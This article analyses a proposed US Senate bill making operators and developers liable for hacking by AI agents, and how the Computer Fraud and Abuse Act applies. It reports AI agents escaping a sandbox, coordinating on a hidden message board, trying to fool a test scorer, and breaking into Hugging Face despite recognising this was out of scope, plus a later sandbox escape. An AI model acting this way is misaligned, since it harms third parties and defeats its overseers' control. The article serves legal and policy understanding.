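# The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill on hacking by AI agents

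## What the bill proposes and the incidents behind it

The AI Agent Accountability Act is a proposed United States law on hacking by AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it on October 1, 2026. The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and has three parts. First, the CFAA would apply to operators, the companies or people that run an agent, if they knowingly run one that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Second, developers, the companies or people that build an agent or the model inside it, would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Third, the US attorney general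 and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a CFAA hacking offense.

That outline follows the summary by MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), a report for the news site Nextgov, described the liability as criminal and civil for operators as well as developers. MeriTalk paraphrased the provisions without quoting them, so a word like "recklessly" may be the senators' statutory term or a reporter's shorthand, a difference that can decide a criminal case.

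### AI agents, developers and operators

An AI agent works toward a goal on its own, choosing its own steps, whereas a chatbot replies to a message and then waits for the next one. The law firm Dickinson Wright explained in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that an agent may log into accounts, browse the web, run code it has written, send email or move data, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Most current agents are built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. A program around the model, which engineers call a harness, treats some of that text as commands, runs them and feeds the results back to the model. This repeats until the task ends or the agent hits a limit. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) quoted a common definition of agents as systems that "perceive context, set and update goals, plan, and take action"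 through tools.

AI agents need access to be useful, so their operators usually give them passwords, accounts and a network connection. Problems arise when an agent goes beyond that access, for instance by trying a password left exposed on a public web page.

If a hospital rents an agent from an AI company to handle its billing, the AI company is the developer and the hospital is the operator. (Hawley tends to say "user" where others say operator.) Real supply chains are often longer. Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), counted a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customizes and deploys the agent, and the user who gives it a task. Dickinson Wright added the employee who starts an agent without telling the IT or legal department. Not all of these people fit neatly into the two categories, and a business that builds its own agent on a freely downloadable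 model could plausibly be both developer and operator. So could an AI company that runs its own agents in-house, as OpenAI did in the breach that did most to prompt the bill.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. The two most detailed investigations agree that this happened during an evaluation, which measures what a model can do, though other accounts place it during training, when a company is still shaping a model's behavior. In its technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to runs of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. OpenAI had also disabled some safeguards so that the scores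 would reflect the models' full ability.

Earlier, on May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get onto the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages, failed, and left a file on the server. Four days later another agent deliberately left a note there, asking whether any other agent could upload a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26 agents had used the server to get onto the internet, and around that time an internal OpenAI team noticed some of this activity.

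More warnings came in late June, when agents in an ExploitGym evaluation run gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to the evaluation and the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI took it offline the next day, blocked the weak points it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the significance of agents communicating with one another. If the bill had been law, prosecutors would probably have examined the ten days between the alert and the restart closely, because the bill's developer provision depends on what a company knew or had reason to know.

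On July 8 the agents built a new message board. Most of what is known about what happened on it comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and reasoning logs. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board. By July 13 roughly 1,200 had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

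The number of agents OpenAI launched is less certain. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told the hearing it was about 10,000. Wijk and colleagues wrote "tens of thousands", and their written report is probably the safer source. If Painter's figure is right, about one agent in eight found the board; if theirs is right, the share was smaller. The other counts are also approximate. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they called often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity.

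The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues to how their test's automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as set, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit did not allow it, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. They soon worked out how to generate the "flag", a string of data that serves as proof of success, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check. Hundreds of agents divided up the work of getting around the check they expected, with one agent handing out many of the assignments, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. OpenAI (2026) had given a simpler motive in its first public statement, saying that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and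 colleagues had access to the agents' messages and reasoning, and their explanation fits better with the days of work on the scorer that came before the attack.

They also found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. This is awkward for a hacking law because the reasoning that looks most like a guilty mind is in the agents' logs, while OpenAI described the whole episode as unintended.

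The agents got from the sandbox to the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in public, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to widen their access. Between July 11 and July 13 they compromised parts of its production infrastructure, the live systems behind the service. OpenAI counted 41 server processes on which the agents had run code, and found that they had downloaded four private code repositories, credentials and a limited amount of internal data. The agents went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* that Hugging Face's reconstruction recovered about 17,600 separate actions by the agents from July 9 to July 13. The agents ran on two models. An internal research model that OpenAI never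 planned to release did most of the damage. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold commercially in a version with its safeguards on.

OpenAI's July updates listed four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face that agents had entered with exposed credentials. The agents relayed their traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI did not learn that agents it had built and run were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended. That day, after an alert about separate activity inside its network, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials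 in its response to the break-in. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

### The other incidents

More cases came out over the following months. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that AI firms had disclosed several instances of their models hacking government websites and outside companies. Most of the publicly described cases involve OpenAI, though Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has disclosed that its models gained access to three organizations.

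Agents also targeted an Australian government website that holds health information, according to Dickinson Wright. The firm pointed out that health privacy laws can apply when an agent reaches such data.

Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the U.S. Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and had tried to hack an Education Department website. In November, the law firm Dickinson Wright referred to attempted hacks of the SEC and the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau's parent. The two accounts leave it unclear how far the agents got, which could matter legally because reading data that a website offers to the public is different from breaking in. The firm also mentioned more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website, which probe the site for openings but don't necessarily get through any.

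There is weaker evidence that AI agents carried out an attack in May on RubyGems, a registry of shared code that programmers download. The attack involved hundreds of packages and forced the registry to pause new signups. Independent researchers later attributed it to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI has said it is investigating.

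According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties about its agents' behavior, which ranged from bypassing access controls to spamming websites. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that companies may never report many of these incidents.

### From op-ed to announcement

Hawley set out his plan in a *Washington Post* op-ed on September 29, 2026. He wrote that corporations should be liable when they "design the agents in a reckless fashion" and users when they deploy agents recklessly, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Prosecutors could bring criminal charges against companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. Users who knowingly deploy an agent and allow it to commit crimes would also face charges.

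That same day, President Donald Trump met AI executives at the White House, where they signed voluntary safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Also that day, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach under the state's computer-access law.

On September 30 Hawley chaired a hearing of a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee on attacks by AI agents. He argued that agents are products and that their makers should answer for the harm these products do. He had invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before. It was unclear then when Hawley would introduce his bill, and his office did not respond to MeriTalk's question about it before publication.

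Hawley and Murphy announced the bill the next day. The op-ed referred to companies that *know* what their agents can do. According to MeriTalk's summary, the announced bill would also cover developers that had *reason to know*, meaning that they had facts from which a reasonable person would have inferred what their agents could do. This difference could be important. The senators may have toughened the proposal before the announcement, or the op-ed may have described the same draft more loosely.

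Reports conflict on whether the senators had formally introduced the bill. Senators can announce a bill in a press release, but to introduce it, one of them must submit the text to the Senate, which gives it a number and normally refers it to a committee. Graham wrote on October 1 that the senators "have introduced" the legislation. Hawley's press release of the same day, which Targeted News Service carried, used "announced". On October 2 LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, a report for a privacy professionals' association, wrote of "plans" to introduce it, citing Axios. Dickinson Wright was still using "announced" on November 9.

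The bill is best described as an announced proposal whose introduction is unconfirmed. The sponsor's own wording should count for more than a reporter's, and none of these accounts gives the bill number that the Senate would have assigned if the bill had been introduced. They also don't name a committee or any sponsor besides Hawley and Murphy, and no report of a later step had surfaced by early December 2026.

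A search for the bill can easily turn up the AI AGENT Act, a different bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Warner's bill does have a number, S. 5051. He introduced it on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, and cited the incident when he announced it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm. But it is mainly a consumer and competition measure. According to Goodman, the discussion draft would let people use agents of their choice on large online platforms and require those agents to act in their users' interests.

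## Why current hacking law struggles with AI agents

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1984 to punish people who deliberately break into computers. That version covered only government computers and those holding national security or financial data. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", which now includes practically every machine on the internet. The act applies to companies as well as individuals, and one of its offenses already involves recklessness. But to convict someone of a break-in, prosecutors generally have to prove that a person meant to get in, and there may be no such person when an AI agent breaks in on its own.

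### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Paragraph (a)(2) covers people who obtain information by getting into a computer without permission or by going beyond the permission they have. Paragraph (a)(5) contains three offenses involving damage. Each combines an act with a result, and prosecutors may have to prove one mental state for the act and another for the result.

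| Offense | Act | Mental state for the act | Result | Mental state for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access | Intentional | Obtaining information | None stated |
| (a)(5)(A) | Causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Knowing | Damage | Intentional |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | Intentional | Damage | Reckless |
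| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | Intentional | Damage and loss | None stated |

The recklessness standard in (a)(5)(B) applies only to the damage. Someone who breaks in on purpose and recklessly crashes a server is guilty under (B). If the crash is purely accidental, they are guilty under (C), provided the victim also suffers a loss. Neither provision covers someone who never meant to break in.

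"Damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting a database clearly damages it, but only copying it may not. "Loss" is broader and includes any reasonable cost to the victim, such as the expense of investigating the break-in and restoring systems, or revenue lost while a service is down. Paragraph (b) also makes it a crime to attempt or conspire to commit any of these offenses.

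Victims can sue under paragraph (g) for compensation or a court order. They normally qualify by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year, but they can also qualify by showing a physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, interference with medical care, or damage to certain federal computers. They have two years to sue, and another clause bars suits over negligent software design. A victim has a lighter burden of proof than a prosecutor but still has to show that the defendant violated the act, so proving that a company was careless is not enough.

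The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't define "without authorization". The Supreme Court gave its main guidance on permission in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. He had a valid login, and the Court held that using it for an improper reason did not exceed his authorized access. The Court described the test as whether the gates are up or down, meaning that a person either may or may not enter a computer, or a particular file, folder or database within it. It left open whether only technical barriers such as passwords count as gates, or whether contracts and policies do too.

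The same test would presumably apply to agents. If a hospital's billing agent reads patient files using its own login, which is meant to open them, it probably hasn't gone through a closed gate, even if nobody wanted it to read them. It would have gone through one if it had used a doctor's stolen password to get into the same files.

### Applying the law to the Hugging Face breach

Most of the elements are easy to prove for OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The company's servers were protected computers, and the agents had no permission to enter them. The agents used credentials that other people had exposed and exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that one flaw revealed local files, including passwords and keys, and the other let the agents run their own code on a live server.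 Exploiting those flaws was unauthorized, even if one argues that leaving a password in public lets anyone use it.

The agents also obtained information by accessing private code, credentials, and five customer datasets whose names and files suggested links to hacking tests. Loss should also be easy to prove, because Hugging Face had to reconstruct thousands of the agents' actions and replace credentials, which almost certainly cost more than $5,000.

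Whether the agents caused damage is less certain. Hugging Face reported no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages, and much of what the agents did was copying. A prosecutor could argue that the agents impaired the system's integrity by running their own code on it and taking administrator control. That argument is reasonable, but (a)(2) would be a safer charge because it doesn't require damage.

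The case against OpenAI fails, or at least becomes very difficult, because the act requires intentional access by a person. OpenAI could be a defendant, since the act's definition of "person" includes corporations. But an analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, quotes a federal appeals court's rule that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". No public evidence suggests that any OpenAI employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the company didn't learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

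OpenAI was running a hacking test and intended its agents to break into test systems that it had the right to attack. That is different from intending them to enter someone else's computer without permission.

The other offenses don't solve the problem. Paragraph (a)(5)(A) doesn't require access, and OpenAI arguably caused commands to reach Hugging Face by running the agents. But prosecutors would have to prove that somebody at OpenAI intended the damage. An attempt normally requires intent to commit the crime, so failed attacks, such as the one on the Education Department's website, are no easier to charge than successful ones. The agents' joint planning would be strong evidence of a conspiracy if they were people, but a conspiracy is an agreement between persons, and the agents are not persons under the act.

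No one can prosecute an AI agent, even when its intent is not hard to discover. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical", according to a complaint against OpenAI summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The Mondaq article, written before the breach, had predicted that prosecutors would struggle to discover what an AI "intended" because its decision-making is opaque.

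### Recklessness and willful blindness

Some lawyers think prosecutors could still make a case. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, proposed using the recklessness offense, (a)(5)(B). OpenAI ran highly capable models on a hacking task, switched off safeguards and left the models a limited route to the internet. A prosecutor or a victim could call that reckless disregard of a known risk. The firm advised companies to write down their reasons before reducing any safeguard, since a documented risk assessment could help rebut a charge of recklessness.

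However, (a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage only when it follows an intentional break-in. Switching off safeguards may show that OpenAI was reckless about what its agents would do, but recklessness alone doesn't meet the requirement of intentional access. Cohen and colleagues quoted this requirement, but their argument for liability rests almost entirely on recklessness.

They also relied on two precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a suit proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had allegedly caused unintended damage to a car's system. Both cases show that a defendant can be liable for software that does unexpected harm. But Morris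 wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche deliberately sent its update to its customers' cars, so only the damage was unintended. OpenAI says it didn't mean its agents to reach Hugging Face at all, and neither precedent deals with unintended access.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from another law firm, was more cautious. It distinguished three situations:

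- A user tells an agent to hack. The agent is then just the user's instrument, and the user is guilty in the ordinary way.
- A user gives a capable agent a vague goal, and it hacks to reach the goal. A court might ask how foreseeable that was, and whether running the agent amounted to knowingly taking part in the break-in.
- An agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator expected or allowed. The firm thought criminal intent would be much harder to prove here.

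The breach looks most like the last of these, but the firm assumed that there had been no similar incidents before. It said that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change its analysis. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards, and it had restarted its tests after its own monitoring found agents misbehaving.

A prosecutor might use those warnings to argue willful blindness, a doctrine under which courts treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. The public record doesn't fit the doctrine very well. OpenAI's staff looked into the June alert and seem to have misjudged the danger rather than avoided learning about it, which looks more like negligence. Internal emails or messages could show otherwise.

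### The argument that an agent is only a tool

Others say that existing law is adequate because an agent is software, and people are responsible for the software they use. Dickinson Wright based this argument on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on acting through others. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a company can't excuse itself by saying that its agent acted on its own. The firm also cited a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit suing OpenAI over the breach, likewise argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with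 landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

This is a good argument for attributing the break-in to OpenAI. If the agents were OpenAI's tools, then OpenAI entered Hugging Face's computers, but not necessarily intentionally. Similarly, a driver whose brakes fail and who crashes into a neighbor's garden may have to pay for the fence, but hasn't trespassed on purpose.

Prosecutors could prove intent more easily if courts treated agents like employees. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf and within the scope of the job, and the employee's intent then counts as the company's. Under that rule, the agents' logs would be very damaging evidence, although OpenAI could reply that the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. But the rule applies to people, and the argument that agents are tools depends on their not being people. To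 convict OpenAI, a prosecutor would have to treat the agents as tools to attribute the act to the company, and as something like employees to attribute the intent. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under the CFAA did so in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which customers can ask to find a product on Amazon and buy it through their own accounts. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this afterward. It sued in November 2025. The courts had to decide whether the agent's visits amounted to hacking when customers had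 permitted them but Amazon had forbidden them.

An older case favored Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had used Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, to send promotional messages. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explained, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite its members' consent. When the company continued after Facebook's written demand to stop, it was accessing Facebook without authorization. In March 2026 a district judge followed similar reasoning and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The judge also accepted that Amazon had lost more than $5,000, counting the hours its employees spent building tools to block Comet.

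The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on August 4. Writing for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, Judge Smith (2026) said Amazon would probably lose on a more basic point, because Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant works inside a browser on the customer's machine. It takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on what to do next, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The panel concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

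Smith also ruled out the Assistant itself as the intruder. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. It also worried that ordinary shoppers could become criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

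The panel did not decide whether Amazon's refusal made the visits unauthorized, so it did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It limited its decision to the facts before it and said that Perplexity might still be liable under other laws, or under the CFAA if the company controlled an agent differently. The case went back to the district court, where Amazon can try to build a stronger record.

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, responded to the ruling by advising AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. Following that advice would make a company harder to hold liable under the CFAA, and might make its customers easier to hold liable, without necessarily making its agents any safer.

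OpenAI can't make much use of the ruling on access. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which Hugging Face said OpenAI had run the test on its own infrastructure. There was no customer in between, so if agents are tools, OpenAI was the only one using these. But the ruling probably does help OpenAI on intent. It doesn't allow an agent to be treated as a person with a guilty mind, and the rule of lenity makes courts wary of novel readings of the act such as Ballard Spahr's. Ballard Spahr and Alston & Bird both published their analyses shortly before the decision, and Alston & Bird had treated the district judge's order as a sign that courts might focus on the companies that develop and supervise agents.

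### State law and the suits against OpenAI

California's own hacking law, section 502 of the Penal Code, applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. Covering those who cause access makes it easier to apply the law to a company that starts an agent but never accesses the target itself. The law also requires knowledge, a somewhat lower standard than intent.

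LASST based its suit on this law. It claims OpenAI's company and foundation caused the break-in, took data and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems. It is seeking a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, directly or through its agents, but not damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face had indicated that it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia had agreed in September to buy Hugging Face.

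LASST also relies on AB 316, a 2025 California law in force since January 2026, to counter the objection that the agents acted alone. In civil cases where AI has allegedly harmed the plaintiff, a defendant that developed, modified or used the AI can't argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 removes a defense, but a plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports LASST's argument that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack. The company's own timeline partly supports this, since staff saw agents misbehaving on an internal server in June. But a court could decide that OpenAI had to know the agents would break into another company, not just that they were misbehaving.

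LASST has two further problems. The agents didn't hack LASST, so it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It cites dozens of hours that staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators and the public. A judge may doubt that this injury is sufficient, or that AI caused it "to the plaintiff", as AB 316 requires. The second problem is that the Ninth Circuit said in the Perplexity case that Amazon's claims under section 502 and the CFAA "rise and fall together". This is probably the smaller problem, because California courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law and the decision concerned an agent with a separate user.

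OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledges that the breach was serious. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has pointed to the technical report it published, its decision to slow development, and a model it held back for failing to meet its safety standards. Those steps may make an injunction seem less necessary, but they don't show that the July break-in was legal.

Florida's suit rests on different law. The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the breach. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a post by the privacy group EPIC, described the suit as a case about marketing. OpenAI allegedly advertised ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. The Florida Attorney General sued under the state's deceptive-practices act and common law, which judges develop through their decisions.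 On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. The state's allegations now involve agents, but its main claims don't require proof that anyone intended to hack a computer.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also chose claims that don't depend on that kind of intent. He sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that its poorly secured testing violates the Unfair Competition Law and is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California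 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The complaint could also matter in hacking cases because of the incidents it describes. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly reported only 27. In one alleged case from September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. The allegations are unproven, but if they are accurate, OpenAI will find it much harder to claim that it could not have anticipated the next break-in.

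Victims can also sue for negligence or product liability under state law, neither of which requires intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made this point in connection with the September Senate hearing but expected "a lot of confusing case law", Liu reported. Ohm said he would prefer a clearer statute.

### What a new law would have to add

The government can't fill the gap by enforcing the CFAA more aggressively. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. But an executive order can't create a crime, and Alston & Bird noted that this one doesn't expand the CFAA. The order mainly helps against people who tell their agents to hack, which was already a crime under the CFAA.

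Current hacking law does not cover a company that takes a serious and unjustified risk that its agent will break into someone's computer, if nobody at the company intends the break-in. Britain may have the same problem. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, a commentary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause cyber harm should be an offense, since Britain's 1990 hacking law may not cover it.

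For the law to cover that company, Congress would have to treat the agent's entry as the company's own act. It would also have to require a less demanding mental state than intent to break in, and apply that requirement to the decision to build or run the agent. Existing laws make only one of these changes. AB 316 stops companies from blaming the agent but does not remove the need to prove knowledge. (a)(5)(B) accepts recklessness, but only after an intentional break-in.

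Congress would also have to decide which harms count. The existing recklessness offense requires damage, so it may not cover an agent that only copies files. According to MeriTalk's summary, the Hawley-Murphy bill would cover operators whose agents recklessly cause "damage or loss". If the final text uses "or", the bill could apply even when the only harm is the cost of investigating a break-in.

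## When the operator of an agent would be liable

The Hawley-Murphy bill would make operators liable for hacking by agents they run, even if they never meant to break into anything. According to MeriTalk's summary, the CFAA would cover an operator who "knowingly" runs an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". Without the bill's text, any analysis of when an operator would be liable has to rely on that summary and on Hawley's descriptions of his plan.

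The summary leaves two points unclear. First, operators may have to know only that an agent is running, or also that it could hack. Second, "recklessly" describes the agent, but recklessness is a state of mind, and legally software has none. Depending on how courts settled these points, the provision could cover a few people who knowingly take risks with dangerous agents or almost anyone whose agent goes wrong.

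### What the operator must know

Read literally, the bill requires operators to know only that they are running an agent. Prosecutors could easily prove this against anyone who had typed a task into one. The requirement would still protect people whose email program contained an agent they had never noticed, or whose computer was running one that a criminal had installed.

葉 (2026) worded the test differently in a Chinese-language report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. In that version, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. This would be much harder to prove. Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many states have followed, people know that a result will follow only if they are aware that it is practically certain (UMKC School of Law, *Model Penal Code*).

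Few operators are that sure their agent will hack unless they tell it to, and those who do are already guilty under the CFAA. According to 葉, a witness at the September Senate hearing described a case of deliberate misuse in which an AI model guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. A bill that covered only cases like this would add little to existing law. 葉's report was a digest of foreign coverage, so its wording is weak evidence of what the senators wrote.

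Courts could also require operators to know that their agent is *able* to hack. Anyone who runs a good coding agent arguably meets this requirement, because the skills needed to break into software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it.

Hawley's own descriptions leave the standard unclear. In his op-ed, as MeriTalk reported it, he proposed making users liable for deploying agents recklessly, but he seemed to reserve criminal charges for those who knowingly deploy an agent and allow it to commit crimes. Roll Call described the criminal part as covering users who deploy an agent *to* commit crimes. That wording covers only users who want the crime to happen, while MeriTalk's might also cover users who simply failed to stop it. Hawley may have planned one standard for lawsuits and a stricter one for prosecutions, and MeriTalk's later summary of the bill may have merged the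 two.

If MeriTalk's summary is accurate, courts would probably take a middle position and require that the operator was at least reckless about the break-in. Under the Model Penal Code, a single stated mental state covers every part of an offense unless the statute distinguishes between the parts. MeriTalk's wording does distinguish between them, applying "knowingly" to running the agent and "recklessly" to the harm, but it gives no mental state for the break-in itself. Where a mental state is missing, the code requires at least recklessness.

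The code doesn't bind federal courts, but the Supreme Court has taken a similar approach. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), prosecutors charged a man with possessing a gun while in the country unlawfully. The Court required proof that he knew about his immigration status as well as the gun, partly because owning a gun is usually innocent. Running an AI agent is usually innocent too, so a court would probably want proof that the operator was at least aware of a risk of hacking.

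### What counts as reckless

Under the Model Penal Code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Suppose a hospital's billing agent breaks into an insurer's computers. The manager who runs the agent is reckless only if she was aware that it might do something like this. If she should have seen the risk but didn't, she is at most negligent.

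The U.S. Supreme Court used nearly the same definition in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which held that recklessness was enough to convict someone of making threats. The Court described recklessness as "insufficient concern with risk, rather than awareness of impending harm" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Counterman v. Colorado*). An operator could therefore be reckless even if they thought a break-in was unlikely.

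No fixed probability makes a risk substantial, and the reason for taking it matters. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's chief drafter, who said that taking even a substantial risk need not be reckless if it serves a proper purpose. His example was a surgeon, who may have good reason to attempt a dangerous operation. Similarly, a hospital might be justified in running a somewhat unpredictable agent to keep its emergency systems working, but someone using the same agent to get concert tickets would have a much weaker excuse.

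An operator probably wouldn't be liable just for knowing that agents sometimes hack, which most professional operators know after the incidents of 2026. The risk in any one run may be tiny, and using a popular agent in the ordinary way is hardly a gross deviation from normal behavior. Prosecutors would look for something more specific, such as an earlier break-in by the same agent, a dismissed alert, or a password that gave the agent far more access than the task required.

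The same facts suggest how operators could protect themselves. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* argued that more powerful agents should have more controls. An agent that summarizes memos would need few, while one that can log into live systems and run code would need limited credentials, human approval for important actions and detailed logs. The article proposed regulation and did not interpret the bill, but an operator who used those controls would be difficult to call reckless.

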